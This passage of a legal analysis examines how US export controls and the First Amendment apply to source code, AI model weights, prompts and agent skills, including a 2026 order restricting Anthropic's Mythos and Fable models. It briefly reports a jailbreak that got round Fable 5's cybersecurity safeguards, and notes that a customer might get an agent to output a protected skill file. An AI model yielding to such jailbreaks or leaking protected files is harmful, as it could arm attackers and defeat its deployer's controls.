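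*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is the encryption ruling that still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter containing a program without a licence, but not the same program in electronic form. The district court ruled for the government because it considered code mainly functional. The Sixth Circuit reversed and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can.

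The Sixth Circuit sent the case back because the rules had changed, and did not strike down the controls. It said that a court should consider the functional side of code when weighing the government's interests, and that the test for this is intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, a restriction must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and must not burden much more speech than necessary.

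The Second Circuit applied that test in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), and the government's side won. The hacker magazine *2600* had posted DeCSS, a program that removes the copy protection from DVDs, and film studios sued under a copyright law that bans distributing such tools. The court agreed that code is speech and did not exclude object code, noting that a recipe is still speech even though cooking requires an oven. But it upheld an order against posting the program or knowingly linking to it, because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs rather than the information its code conveyed to readers.

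The court explained that code can justify more regulation than a recipe or a blueprint because a program can take effect immediately, without anyone understanding it, and the internet can spread the result everywhere. A recipe or blueprint has no effect until a person understands it, decides to follow it and acts.

The Sixth and Second Circuits both treated the same code as expressive and functional at once, although these rulings are often presented as a split between expressive and functional code. In both courts, the level of scrutiny depended on which aspect of the code the government was regulating. A rule aimed at the code's function has to pass intermediate scrutiny, while one aimed at its message has to pass strict scrutiny. Few rules survive strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and the narrowest workable restriction.

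### The Defense Distributed litigation

The firearm exception in section 734.7(c) grew out of a dispute that began in 2013, when Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation, posted files for a plastic pistol that people could make on a 3D printer. The State Department told it to remove the files while officials decided whether they were technical data under the ITAR. Defense Distributed took them down, then sued in 2015, arguing that the demand was a prior restraint.

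The district court in Texas refused to suspend the controls while the case continued, and the Fifth Circuit upheld that refusal in 2016. Two of the three judges relied on the balance of harms. They reasoned that the organisation could post the files later if it won, but that nobody could get them back if it posted them immediately and then lost. The majority did not decide the First Amendment question. Judge Edith Jones addressed it in her dissent and thought the government was probably violating the Constitution.

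In 2018 the State Department settled and agreed to let the organisation publish. A group of states sued to stop this, and in 2019 a federal judge in Seattle set aside the department's action because of procedural failings. The government then moved export control of most civilian firearms to the Commerce Department, under rules that included the exception for ready-to-print files. States challenged that too and won an order blocking the transfer of the files, but the Ninth Circuit overturned it in 2021, holding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the decision under ordinary administrative law. According to a BIS notice in the Federal Register (2021), the ruling took effect on 26 May, and people who need a licence for such files must apply to the Commerce Department.

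In a parallel case, Defense Distributed challenged a 2018 New Jersey law that makes it a crime to distribute digital instructions for printing guns to anyone without a manufacturer's licence. The Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of the challenge in early 2026. It rejected the argument that the First Amendment covers all computer code and held that protection depends on what the particular code expresses and how people use it. Defense Distributed's complaint had not given enough facts about its files. The ruling makes a First Amendment claim harder to bring for a file nobody can read, such as a set of model weights, than for text in plain English.

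After more than a decade, no appeals court has ruled in these cases on whether the federal control on gun files violates the First Amendment. Section 734.7(c) is therefore evidence that BIS can write an exception for published files that drive machines and keep it in force for years, but it doesn't prove that such an exception is constitutional.

### Prior restraint and a licence for weights

A prior restraint stops speech before it happens, through a court order or a licence requirement, instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. But the government dropped that case after another newspaper published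 similar information.

A licensing system needs safeguards even when the First Amendment doesn't protect some of the material it covers. The usual safeguards come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court case about film censorship. The censor must decide within a short fixed time, a court must be able to rule promptly, and the government must go to court to justify any ban. Other cases require clear standards, so that an official can't refuse permission for an unstated reason.

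BIS's ordinary procedures don't fit this model. The applicant has to persuade BIS, and ECRA exempts BIS's decisions from most ordinary judicial review, although a court can still hear a constitutional claim. The Ninth Circuit panel criticised similar features in 1999. They matter little for a shipment of valves, but they would be a serious weakness in a rule requiring BIS's permission to publish weights or skills.

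Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that the government should build First Amendment protections into any regime that licenses them. This is sound advice because leaving the protections out is riskier than including them. Unneeded protections would subject the government to some extra deadlines and court hearings, but if courts hold that weights are speech, they could strike down a regime without safeguards just when the government is relying on it to stop a dangerous release.

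Government lawyers could cite *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) in reply. The Supreme Court held there that permit requirements don't need the full *Freedman* procedures if they don't depend on the content of speech. A threshold based on training computation doesn't depend on content, since it applies equally to a model trained on poetry and one trained on chemistry. A rule based on dangerous knowledge would be harder to defend on this ground.

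Deadlines also create a problem specific to weights, which nobody can recall once they are released. If testing a model takes eight weeks and the deadline is four, automatic approval would allow release before testing is finished. The law could instead require the government to apply to a court before the deadline, with the restriction staying in place while a judge considers the evidence. That would respect the developer's right to a prompt decision without allowing release just because testing was slow.

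Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government limited room to regulate open-weight models. The government has more room to regulate weights that a company keeps on its own servers, because a secret transfer to one foreign customer isn't publication. In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), the Ninth Circuit considered a company that had given a French firm technical help with rocket and missile parts. It held that the ITAR could restrict such help if the information was significantly and directly related to weapons and the company knew or had reason to know of its use in weapons.

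### Whether weights or prompts have the stronger claim

Scholars disagree about whether the First Amendment protects weights. The Lawfare essay that recounts Bernstein's case argues that people read and write source code, whereas weights only instruct a machine. That difference is real but can't settle the matter on its own, because a music file is also a long string of numbers that nobody can read, and the First Amendment clearly protects the song. The better argument against protecting weights is that a music file plays something a musician composed, while a model produces answers that nobody composed in advance.

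A different essay in Lawfare argues the opposite, that language models are models of expressive activity and deserve treatment as "pure speech" under strict scrutiny. This fits the way developers make the models, from enormous amounts of human writing, but that origin doesn't mean that someone who sends a model file to a data centre is expressing anything.

A further essay in Lawfare argues that the classification hardly matters, because a law can restrict weights for what they do, and courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on source code. *Corley* and *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022) support this well. In *Green*, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the copyright law at issue in *Corley*. The export cases support it less. The court in *Junger* didn't decide whether the controls were valid, and the government lost every ruling in *Bernstein*, though the Ninth Circuit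 later withdrew the last one.

Another argument for protecting a model's answers, made in TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), relies on the public's right to encounter ideas and judge them, so it doesn't require a human speaker. Salib, however, argues in the *Washington University Law Review* that there is no protected speech without a protected speaker, and that neither the developer nor the user has conceived what the model produces. He still accepts some weaker protection when the government regulates tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers. On his view, a control on weights would therefore face a modest constitutional test.

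None of these difficulties applies to an ordinary prompt. A person wrote it, other people can read it, and it conveys what the writer thinks should happen and often why. Salib's objection that AI outputs lack a human speaker supports protecting prompts, which have one. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, argues that regulating the contents of documents that set out a model's values raises First Amendment problems. Developers also use some system prompts to set out a model's values, though at run time instead of in training.

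The argument for giving prompts less First Amendment protection is that they are written to make an agent act. For example, a security researcher might write a four-page skill on finding flaws in industrial controllers, which an agent then follows to attack a test machine while the researcher is asleep. In *Corley* the court allowed more regulation of code because code works without human comprehension, and so does this skill. A year earlier, in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit had denied full protection to a program that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. The seller had told customers to follow its signals mechanically, so the words were meant to trigger an action without anyone using their judgement, as a prompt that an agent obeys also seems to be.

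But the same four pages could also be a textbook chapter, and a human reader would learn the same things from them. *Vartuli*, by contrast, involved bare signals to buy or sell, which taught the customers nothing. The withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion also answered this argument persuasively. It reasoned that if English lost protection whenever a machine could act on it, better machines would steadily shrink freedom of speech without any change in the law.

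Under the First Amendment, how a rule defines what it controls matters as much as the type of file. A control on weights can be based on the amount of computation used in training, which is unrelated to any message. A control on skills would probably have to name subjects, such as finding flaws in controllers, and courts normally apply strict scrutiny to rules that depend on a text's subject. The government could try to describe a function instead, as it does for software in 4D004, but an official would still have to read the skill's English instructions to know whether they performed that function.

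So a prompt written by a person has the stronger First Amendment claim, but it isn't immune from restriction. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a demanding test but upheld a ban on giving foreign terrorist groups training and expert advice, even advice on peaceful methods. The statute covered only speech coordinated with a listed group or given at its direction, and the Court stressed that people could still speak and write independently. By that reasoning, the government has much more freedom to stop a consultant from preparing a skill for a hostile agency than to stop them from posting it publicly.

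The claim is weaker when people are less involved in writing and reading the files. Some developers let software improve prompts automatically, and agents write skills and memories that nobody reads. A file that one machine writes for another has no human author and perhaps no human reader, so Salib's objection applies fully. Scripts in a skill folder fall under the cases on source code.

### What controls can still reach after publication

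Some writers doubt that restrictions on open models would work even if courts allowed them. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* points out that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access, and that foreign users could still get copies through theft or intermediaries. It adds that such controls do little about domestic misuse. The article recommends assessing each model's risks before release and limiting access to the most dangerous ones to vetted researchers. If a government required this, however, the problem of prior restraint would return.

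Khawam, who also worked on the biosecurity paper with Bloomfield, agrees in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. But Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risk if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. The regulations suggest where some of these may be.

Chips are the clearest example, because they remain subject to the EAR whatever happens to the weights, and a free copy of a large model is of little use to someone who can't run it at scale. The BIS rule of November 2026 also restricts exports to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power remotely to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The rule applies whether the model on the chips is open or closed. Such controls don't affect a small model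 that runs on an ordinary laptop.

If a US company fine-tunes an open model on private data, or writes a private scaffold and skills for it, those unpublished additions are still subject to the EAR. A skill containing required technology for a listed item needs the same licence as before.

Outputs are harder to control when a model's weights are open. The Law Reform Institute argues in Just Security that controlled information stays controlled whether a person or a model produced it, and this argument applies whether or not the weights are open. But someone has to export the information. When a company in California answers a question from abroad, the institute can identify that company as the exporter. When a user in Brazil runs a downloaded model on a local machine, the answer never leaves the country, and the American developer may not know that anyone asked.

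## What counts as an export when an AI system is shared or used remotely

Someone who uses a closed model from abroad never receives its weights, system prompt or scaffold. Whether the provider has exported anything depends on the EAR's definitions, and BIS has generally said that providing ordinary cloud software is not an export. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took a different approach to two of Anthropic's models.

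### Sending an item and releasing it

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines an export in section 734.13 of the EAR. The most familiar kind is an actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States "in any manner", which includes emailing an attachment abroad or carrying a laptop out in a suitcase. Items include commodities, technology and software in any form.

The other main kind is the deemed export, a release to a foreign person inside the United States. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. An Indian engineer working in the US on a visa is therefore a foreign person until she gets a green card.

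Under section 734.15, a release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item "reveals" technology or source code, or when people exchange either in speech or writing. The Harvard Law Review essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and that "potential access" isn't one either. So giving someone permission to open a folder is not a release until they open it.

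Section 734.18 says that sending or storing unclassified technology or software isn't an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it, no third party has the means to decrypt it, and nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo. A company can therefore keep an encrypted backup of its skills on a server in Dublin. Section 734.19 covers passwords and other "access information". Someone who hands over a password knowing it will lead to an unauthorised release needs the same authorisation as for the files themselves. It also gives a software licence key the same classification as the software it unlocks.

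### BIS's opinions on cloud software

In October 2008 a company asked BIS whether renting out computing power over the internet was an export. BIS (2009) replied that this rental was a service outside the EAR, because the provider sent the customer no commodity, software or technology. The provider did not have to ask customers their nationality.

The opinion has limits. If a provider sends customers software that isn't public, it has exported that software. Unpublished instructions on how to use the service are technology subject to the EAR. By that reasoning, an unpublished prompting guide that an AI company emails to its foreign customers could be subject to the EAR, even if their use of the model isn't. A provider can also need a licence for a service outside the EAR if it knows the service will help someone make certain weapons.

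BIS also concluded that the provider doesn't export the data that customers produce with the rented computers, because the customer gets the main benefit. An AI company could cite this against the Law Reform Institute, which regards the developer as the exporter of its model's answers. But the provider in 2009 couldn't see what its customers were running, while an AI company runs its own model and can filter its output. This is a large difference, and BIS warned that its opinion might not hold on different facts.

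In a 2011 opinion, BIS applied the same reasoning to a cloud provider's foreign IT administrators. Since the provider isn't the exporter of its customers' data, BIS did not treat the administrators' access as a deemed export by the provider. Export Law Blog objected that anyone who gives a foreign national access to controlled technology makes a deemed export, whether or not they are also an exporter. The objection fits section 734.13 well, because that section depends on the release and not on who benefits from it. Nixon Peabody (2011) pointed out that the opinions left customers responsible for compliance. A company that stores controlled skills with a cloud provider therefore still has to find out who can read them. The opinions also did not settle how the ITAR applies, since BIS was the only main export agency with formal guidance on cloud computing when Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) reviewed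 the subject.

BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) is the opinion closest to the case of a hosted AI model. It covers an online store whose customers use applications on a remote server without downloading them. It concluded that no software is exported, because the foreign user only sends data to the server and gets processed data back. Foreign government users could therefore run certain restricted encryption software on a US server without a licence.

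BIS added that "there may be export of technology in this context" but did not explain what it meant. This hardly matters for a photo editor, because it returns the user's own picture, but a language model can return instructions for making a listed item. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* noted that the opinion also doesn't mention Treasury's sanctions. A provider that lets someone in Iran use its software may break those sanctions by exporting a service, even if BIS sees no export of software.

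### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It was a version of Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, and had safeguards meant to block cybersecurity tasks. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials then learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards. An official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

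On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter, a notice BIS uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for a named item or transaction. The Commerce Department had often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes such letters as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented.

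Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of "the Mythos or Fable models". The requirement applied to every destination and to any foreign person "wherever located", including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date for the requirement.

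He relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA authorises interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

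Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised clients to look for internal tools, sales platforms and other systems that called the models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

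On 26 June Lutnick partly reversed the order. He wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed restricted, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic said Fable 5 would return the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick said the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

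S&P Global (2026) covered a July House hearing at which Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, answered questions about the order. He said that no other departments had formally reviewed the letter and that the law didn't require them to. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review licence applications. A member asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler would not confirm it but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks, and he pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the body that makes such assessments. He also said companies now knew that BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the voluntary process in the president's June executive order. The government had lifted the BIS order but still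 believed it had the power to issue another.

### Whether access was an export

The government's factual case came mostly from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that could give users a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. The government has not published its tests, so outsiders can't tell who was right. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities provided a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

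The legal case is harder to make, because a risk of misuse doesn't turn access into an export. Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might have been trying to control:

- **The weights.** They fit the EAR best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some who might be needed to repair the safeguards.
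- **The answers.** Some might contain controlled technology, and they do reach the user. This could justify blocking dangerous answers, but it doesn't obviously justify blocking a request to translate a recipe.
- **All use of the model.** This matches Anthropic's account of the order, but Rozenshtein doubts that remote use is an export. He thinks the government would have to defend a total ban as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers.

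Rozenshtein still calls the legal authority "plausible". The Harvard Law Review essay is more sceptical. It argues that using Fable 5 doesn't involve a release, because the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code and so learns nothing about how it works.

The essay expects the government to respond by citing distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The essay counters that object code is excluded even though people can reverse engineer it too.

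That comparison only helps with users inside the United States, since sending object code abroad is an export. A better reply is that distillation produces a new set of weights. The new model may behave much like the original, but its maker has not seen the original's weights. Distillation is a good reason for Congress or BIS to write a rule on access, but it doesn't show that the present definition of release covers access.

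The worldwide scope is also hard to justify. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in particular countries, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using it to cover every foreign person. The government could reply that a Chinese agency can easily open an account in Germany under a false name. That is a reasonable argument for restricting anonymous customers outside China, but a poor one for restricting a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's California offices, whose identity the company already knows.

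ECRA requires an interagency and public notice process before the department identifies an emerging technology. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed it. Their letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether other models had the same abilities and whether the department had tested them to the same standard. Kessler later answered that is-informed letters don't need the usual review. That supports the department's use of section 744.22(b), but it doesn't explain why the department could skip the process in section 4817.

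It is also unclear whether the order's wording covers remote access. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the restrictions followed the EAR's own categories: sending or taking the model abroad, moving it between foreign countries, transferring it within a foreign country, or releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. The operative sentence quoted in the press doesn't mention remote access. If those terms had the meaning BIS gave them in its cloud opinions, Anthropic could arguably have kept serving foreign customers without a licence. But Mayer Brown reads the order as treating access through a programming interface as a release, and officials clearly wanted foreign access to stop. Anthropic had little reason to test the literal reading, since it could have faced criminal penalties.

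The old entry for model weights, 4E091, would not have solved the government's problem because it did not restrict the use of models through an interface. The Harvard Law Review essay incorrectly treats the entry as already repealed.

### What the word "model" covered

Lutnick restricted the "Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". This could mean anything from just the weights, perhaps with the architecture code needed to run them, to everything Anthropic supplies under those names, including the system prompt, safety filters and scaffold.

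The order's history gives the wider reading some support. News Times describes Fable 5 as a version of Mythos that Anthropic had blocked from cybersecurity tasks, which suggests that the two may have shared weights. If they did, there would have been little reason to name both in a control on the weights alone. On 26 June Lutnick released Mythos 5 to selected organisations but kept Fable 5 restricted, which makes much more sense for two products with different safeguards than for a single set of weights. The government's main complaint was also about safeguards.

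Each part of the product did not necessarily need its own licence. If an Anthropic engineer had emailed only Fable 5's system prompt to a colleague in London on 15 June, the better view is that the order would not have covered it. The prompt can't find a software flaw without a model, an ordinary reader wouldn't call the prompt a model, and the EAR classifies separate items separately. The same goes for a filter's source code or a general-purpose scaffold sent on its own, though other rules might still have applied to any of these items. A package containing the weights as well as the prompt would have needed a licence on any reading of the order.

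The order had even less bearing on customers' own files. A company in Toronto with a private scaffold and 200 skills lost access to the model but kept its scaffold and skills, and could connect them to another model the same day. A company that passed its foreign users' requests on to Fable 5 faced more risk because, if access counted as an export, it might have been providing that access itself. This is one reason Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider disabling or rerouting such connections.

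### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government in federal district court in Washington, DC, on 23 June. It asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports Legion's claim that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was essential to its platform. Legion argued that the order went beyond ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind many US sanctions. It also relied on that law's protection for informational materials. Mealey's' *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic’s Top-Line AI Restored* (2026) adds that Legion wanted its access back during the case to keep its business from being destroyed.

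Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted. By early December 2026, no ruling had been published on whether the order was lawful.

The withdrawal may have made the case moot, meaning there is no longer a dispute for a court to decide. But stopping the disputed conduct doesn't always end a case if the defendant remains free to resume it. Legion could point to Lutnick's warning that he might reimpose the controls, and to Kessler's testimony. ECRA also limits judicial review, so Legion would probably do better to argue that the department acted wholly outside its powers than that the decision was unreasonable.

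### The 200 skills in three situations

The Ohio valve company from the earlier example can share its library in ways that seem alike to its staff but count differently under the EAR. Suppose the library now includes the skill on designing bellows for a listed valve, and a technology entry covers that skill.

If the company emails the folder to an office in Toronto, it exports every file that is subject to the EAR, even if nobody opens the email. This includes the compiled data reader, because the exclusion for object code applies only to deemed exports. Most of the files are EAR99 and normally need no licence. For the bellows skill, the company has to check the entry's reasons for control against Canada's row on the Country Chart, which has few Xs. Sending the files with end-to-end encryption is still an export, because the company intends a foreign colleague to decrypt and read them.

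The Toronto office then has its own duties. Forwarding the folder to Mexico would be a reexport, and giving it to another Canadian company would be an in-country transfer. If an Indian citizen working as an engineer in Toronto reads the bellows skill, that counts under the EAR as a deemed reexport to India. Section 734.20 has exemptions that may help, including one for regular employees whose employer screens them and has them sign a non-disclosure agreement.

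If a Brazilian engineer on a work visa opens the folder in California, the company has made a deemed export to Brazil, even if the engineer never leaves the United States. The export includes the Python source code and the technology in the skills, but not the compiled data reader. It makes little difference here whether SKILL.md is technology or source code, because the rule covers both.

If the engineer only asks an agent to run a leak test, the agent can use the skill without releasing it. But many agents display the files they read as they work, so the bellows skill could appear on the engineer's screen without anyone asking to see it, and that would be a release.

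The company could also put the library behind an online service. Foreign customers would upload readings from their test benches and receive inspection reports, while the scaffold and the skills stay on a server in Ohio. Under the 2009 and 2014 opinions, the company doesn't export the software by letting customers use it. A report that 3 of 80 valves leaked reveals nothing about the company's methods, but an answer explaining how to design the bellows does, and it is technology sent abroad. A customer might also get the agent to output the whole SKILL.md file, so leaving the bellows skill out of the service would be safer than instructing the agent not to reveal it.

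| File | Emailed to Toronto | Opened by the Brazilian engineer in California | Run behind the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python scaffold | Export | Deemed export | No export |
| Compiled data reader | Export | No deemed export | No export |
| SKILL.md for leak tests | Export | Deemed export | No export unless an answer reveals its technology |
| Bellows skill | Export, and may need a licence | Deemed export, and may need a licence | Same as above, but a revealing answer may need a licence |
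| House style guide | Outside the EAR | Outside the EAR | Outside the EAR |

The last column would change if BIS applied the broad reading of the June order to everyone. Each foreign customer's use of the service might then count as an export of the scaffold and the skills behind it. This would make little practical difference for EAR99 files, but the company might need a licence to use the bellows skill for a customer who never learned anything from it.

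### The Remote Access Security Act

The U.S. Congress has considered the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would give BIS clear authority over remote use by adding "remote access" to ECRA alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The bill defines the term as a foreign person's access to an item through a network connection from somewhere other than the item's location. The definition applies only if the Commerce Secretary determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

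The definition isn't limited to chips or weights. Since "item" includes software and technology, the Secretary could in principle restrict access to a hosted scaffold or skill library. The definition also doesn't require the user to be abroad, so a foreign engineer in California who connected to a server in Ohio could qualify. It is less clear whether a customer has "access" to a skill that an agent uses without showing it to them. The bill refers to the risk from an item's use, which suggests that the customer wouldn't need to read the file, but BIS would probably have to settle this by regulation.

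Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this authority now. The bill is useful but not conclusive evidence, because legislators sometimes write a bill to confirm a power that an agency may already have, and only one chamber has passed this one. BIS's own record is stronger evidence. Its cloud opinions were still on its website in June 2026, and its November 2026 rule on remote computing restricts chip exports according to how the chips are used. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows the earlier position without entirely overturning it.

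The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and the Senate referred it to its banking committee. Senator David McCormick introduced a Senate version in December 2025, which went to the same committee, according to WTF Vote's *Remote Access Security Act*. Neither has become law, and both will expire if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

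## Licences triggered by the user or the use

The Ohio valve company can normally email its EAR99 files abroad without a licence, but it may need one because of who the recipient is or what the work is for. Most of the rules that impose this requirement are in Part 744 of the EAR. Many of them cover every item subject to the EAR, so a plain Python scaffold may need a licence for some customers but not others.

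### The Entity List

The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and people that exporters may supply only with a licence. According to BIS's *Entity List* page, BIS first published the list in February 1997 to warn exporters about organisations that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction programmes, and later widened the grounds for listing.

BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* lets officials list a foreign party if "specific and articulable facts" give them reasonable cause to believe that it acts against US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The party need not have broken any law. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides whom to list. It can't list a US person.

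Each entry states which items need a licence and how BIS will review applications. Many entries cover all items subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items. The requirement applies whenever the listed party is the buyer, an intermediary, the recipient or the end user, so the Ohio company can't avoid it by selling skills to a listed laboratory through an unlisted distributor. BIS allows almost no licence exceptions. The requirement doesn't depend on what the exporter knew, so an exporter who never checked the list still breaks the rule.

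A listing normally covers only the legal entity it names. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least 50 percent owned by listed parties, but it suspended the change in November 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. Unless BIS extends it again, sending a skill library to a listed firm's subsidiary may then require a licence even if it did not before.

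### Chinese AI developers and the list in 2026

Several Chinese AI organisations were on the Entity List before 2026. BIS added Zhipu, a developer of large language models, in January 2025. Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* reported that a later round of 80 additions included twelve organisations involved in AI and supercomputing for China's military.

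Additions then stopped in October 2025. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the list loses value when it stops growing, because buyers keep moving to new intermediaries. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June 2026 that an interagency panel had approved listing the AI developer DeepSeek, the chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms. The Trump administration held back the listings to avoid friction with Beijing.

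In late November BIS listed seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Six are affiliates of the Singapore company Megaspeed. The seventh, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). BIS cited a risk that the companies would divert advanced chips but did not say that they had, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The seven did not include DeepSeek or Alibaba's parent company, and there is no sign that BIS listed either at another time in the year.

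The November entries require a licence for all items subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. An American company would therefore need a licence to send Apex a private library of EAR99 skills, and probably wouldn't get one, even though BIS's concern was chips. The company could send the same library to Alibaba in China without a licence, if no other restriction applied.

If BIS listed DeepSeek on the same terms, American partners would need a licence to give it private skills, scaffold code or unpublished technical advice. DeepSeek could still download anything published. Americans could also still download DeepSeek's models, because the list restricts exports, not imports.

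The Pentagon keeps a separate list of Chinese military companies. It added Alibaba and Baidu in June 2026, which keeps them from getting US defence contracts, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD* (2026). Being on this list doesn't in itself prohibit exports (Morrison Foerster, 2026), but it is a good reason to ask what the customer plans to do with the files.

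### Weapons and military intelligence

An unlisted customer's plans can also trigger a licence requirement. BIS restricts the export of any item subject to the EAR for use in certain nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons activities. The Ohio company would need a licence to send its leak-test skill, which is harmless in a brewery, to a plant that it knew was making nerve agents.

BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* requires a licence when an item is for a military intelligence user or use in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or the countries under the strictest controls, such as Iran. The users include any intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of their armed forces, such as the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. The uses include developing, operating or repairing weapons that support such an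 organisation, and any one of these activities is enough to trigger the requirement. BIS presumes that it will deny a licence. The Commerce Department relied on this section in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

The rule for other military users, BIS's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, is much narrower for China. It covers only items listed in a supplement, which names particular ECCNs and omits EAR99. The Ohio company would therefore need a licence to send its leak-test skill to the Intelligence Bureau, but section 744.21 wouldn't require one to send it to a Chinese tank regiment, even though the skill could be just as useful there.

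### What an exporter "knows"

These rules on use mostly apply when the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, or when BIS has sent a notice. Knowledge includes being aware that the use is highly probable. BIS can infer this awareness from evidence that someone ignored known facts or deliberately avoided learning them. If a buyer asks for skills on reading radar data and gives the address of a military intelligence unit for delivery, the exporter can't defend itself by saying it never asked what the skills were for.

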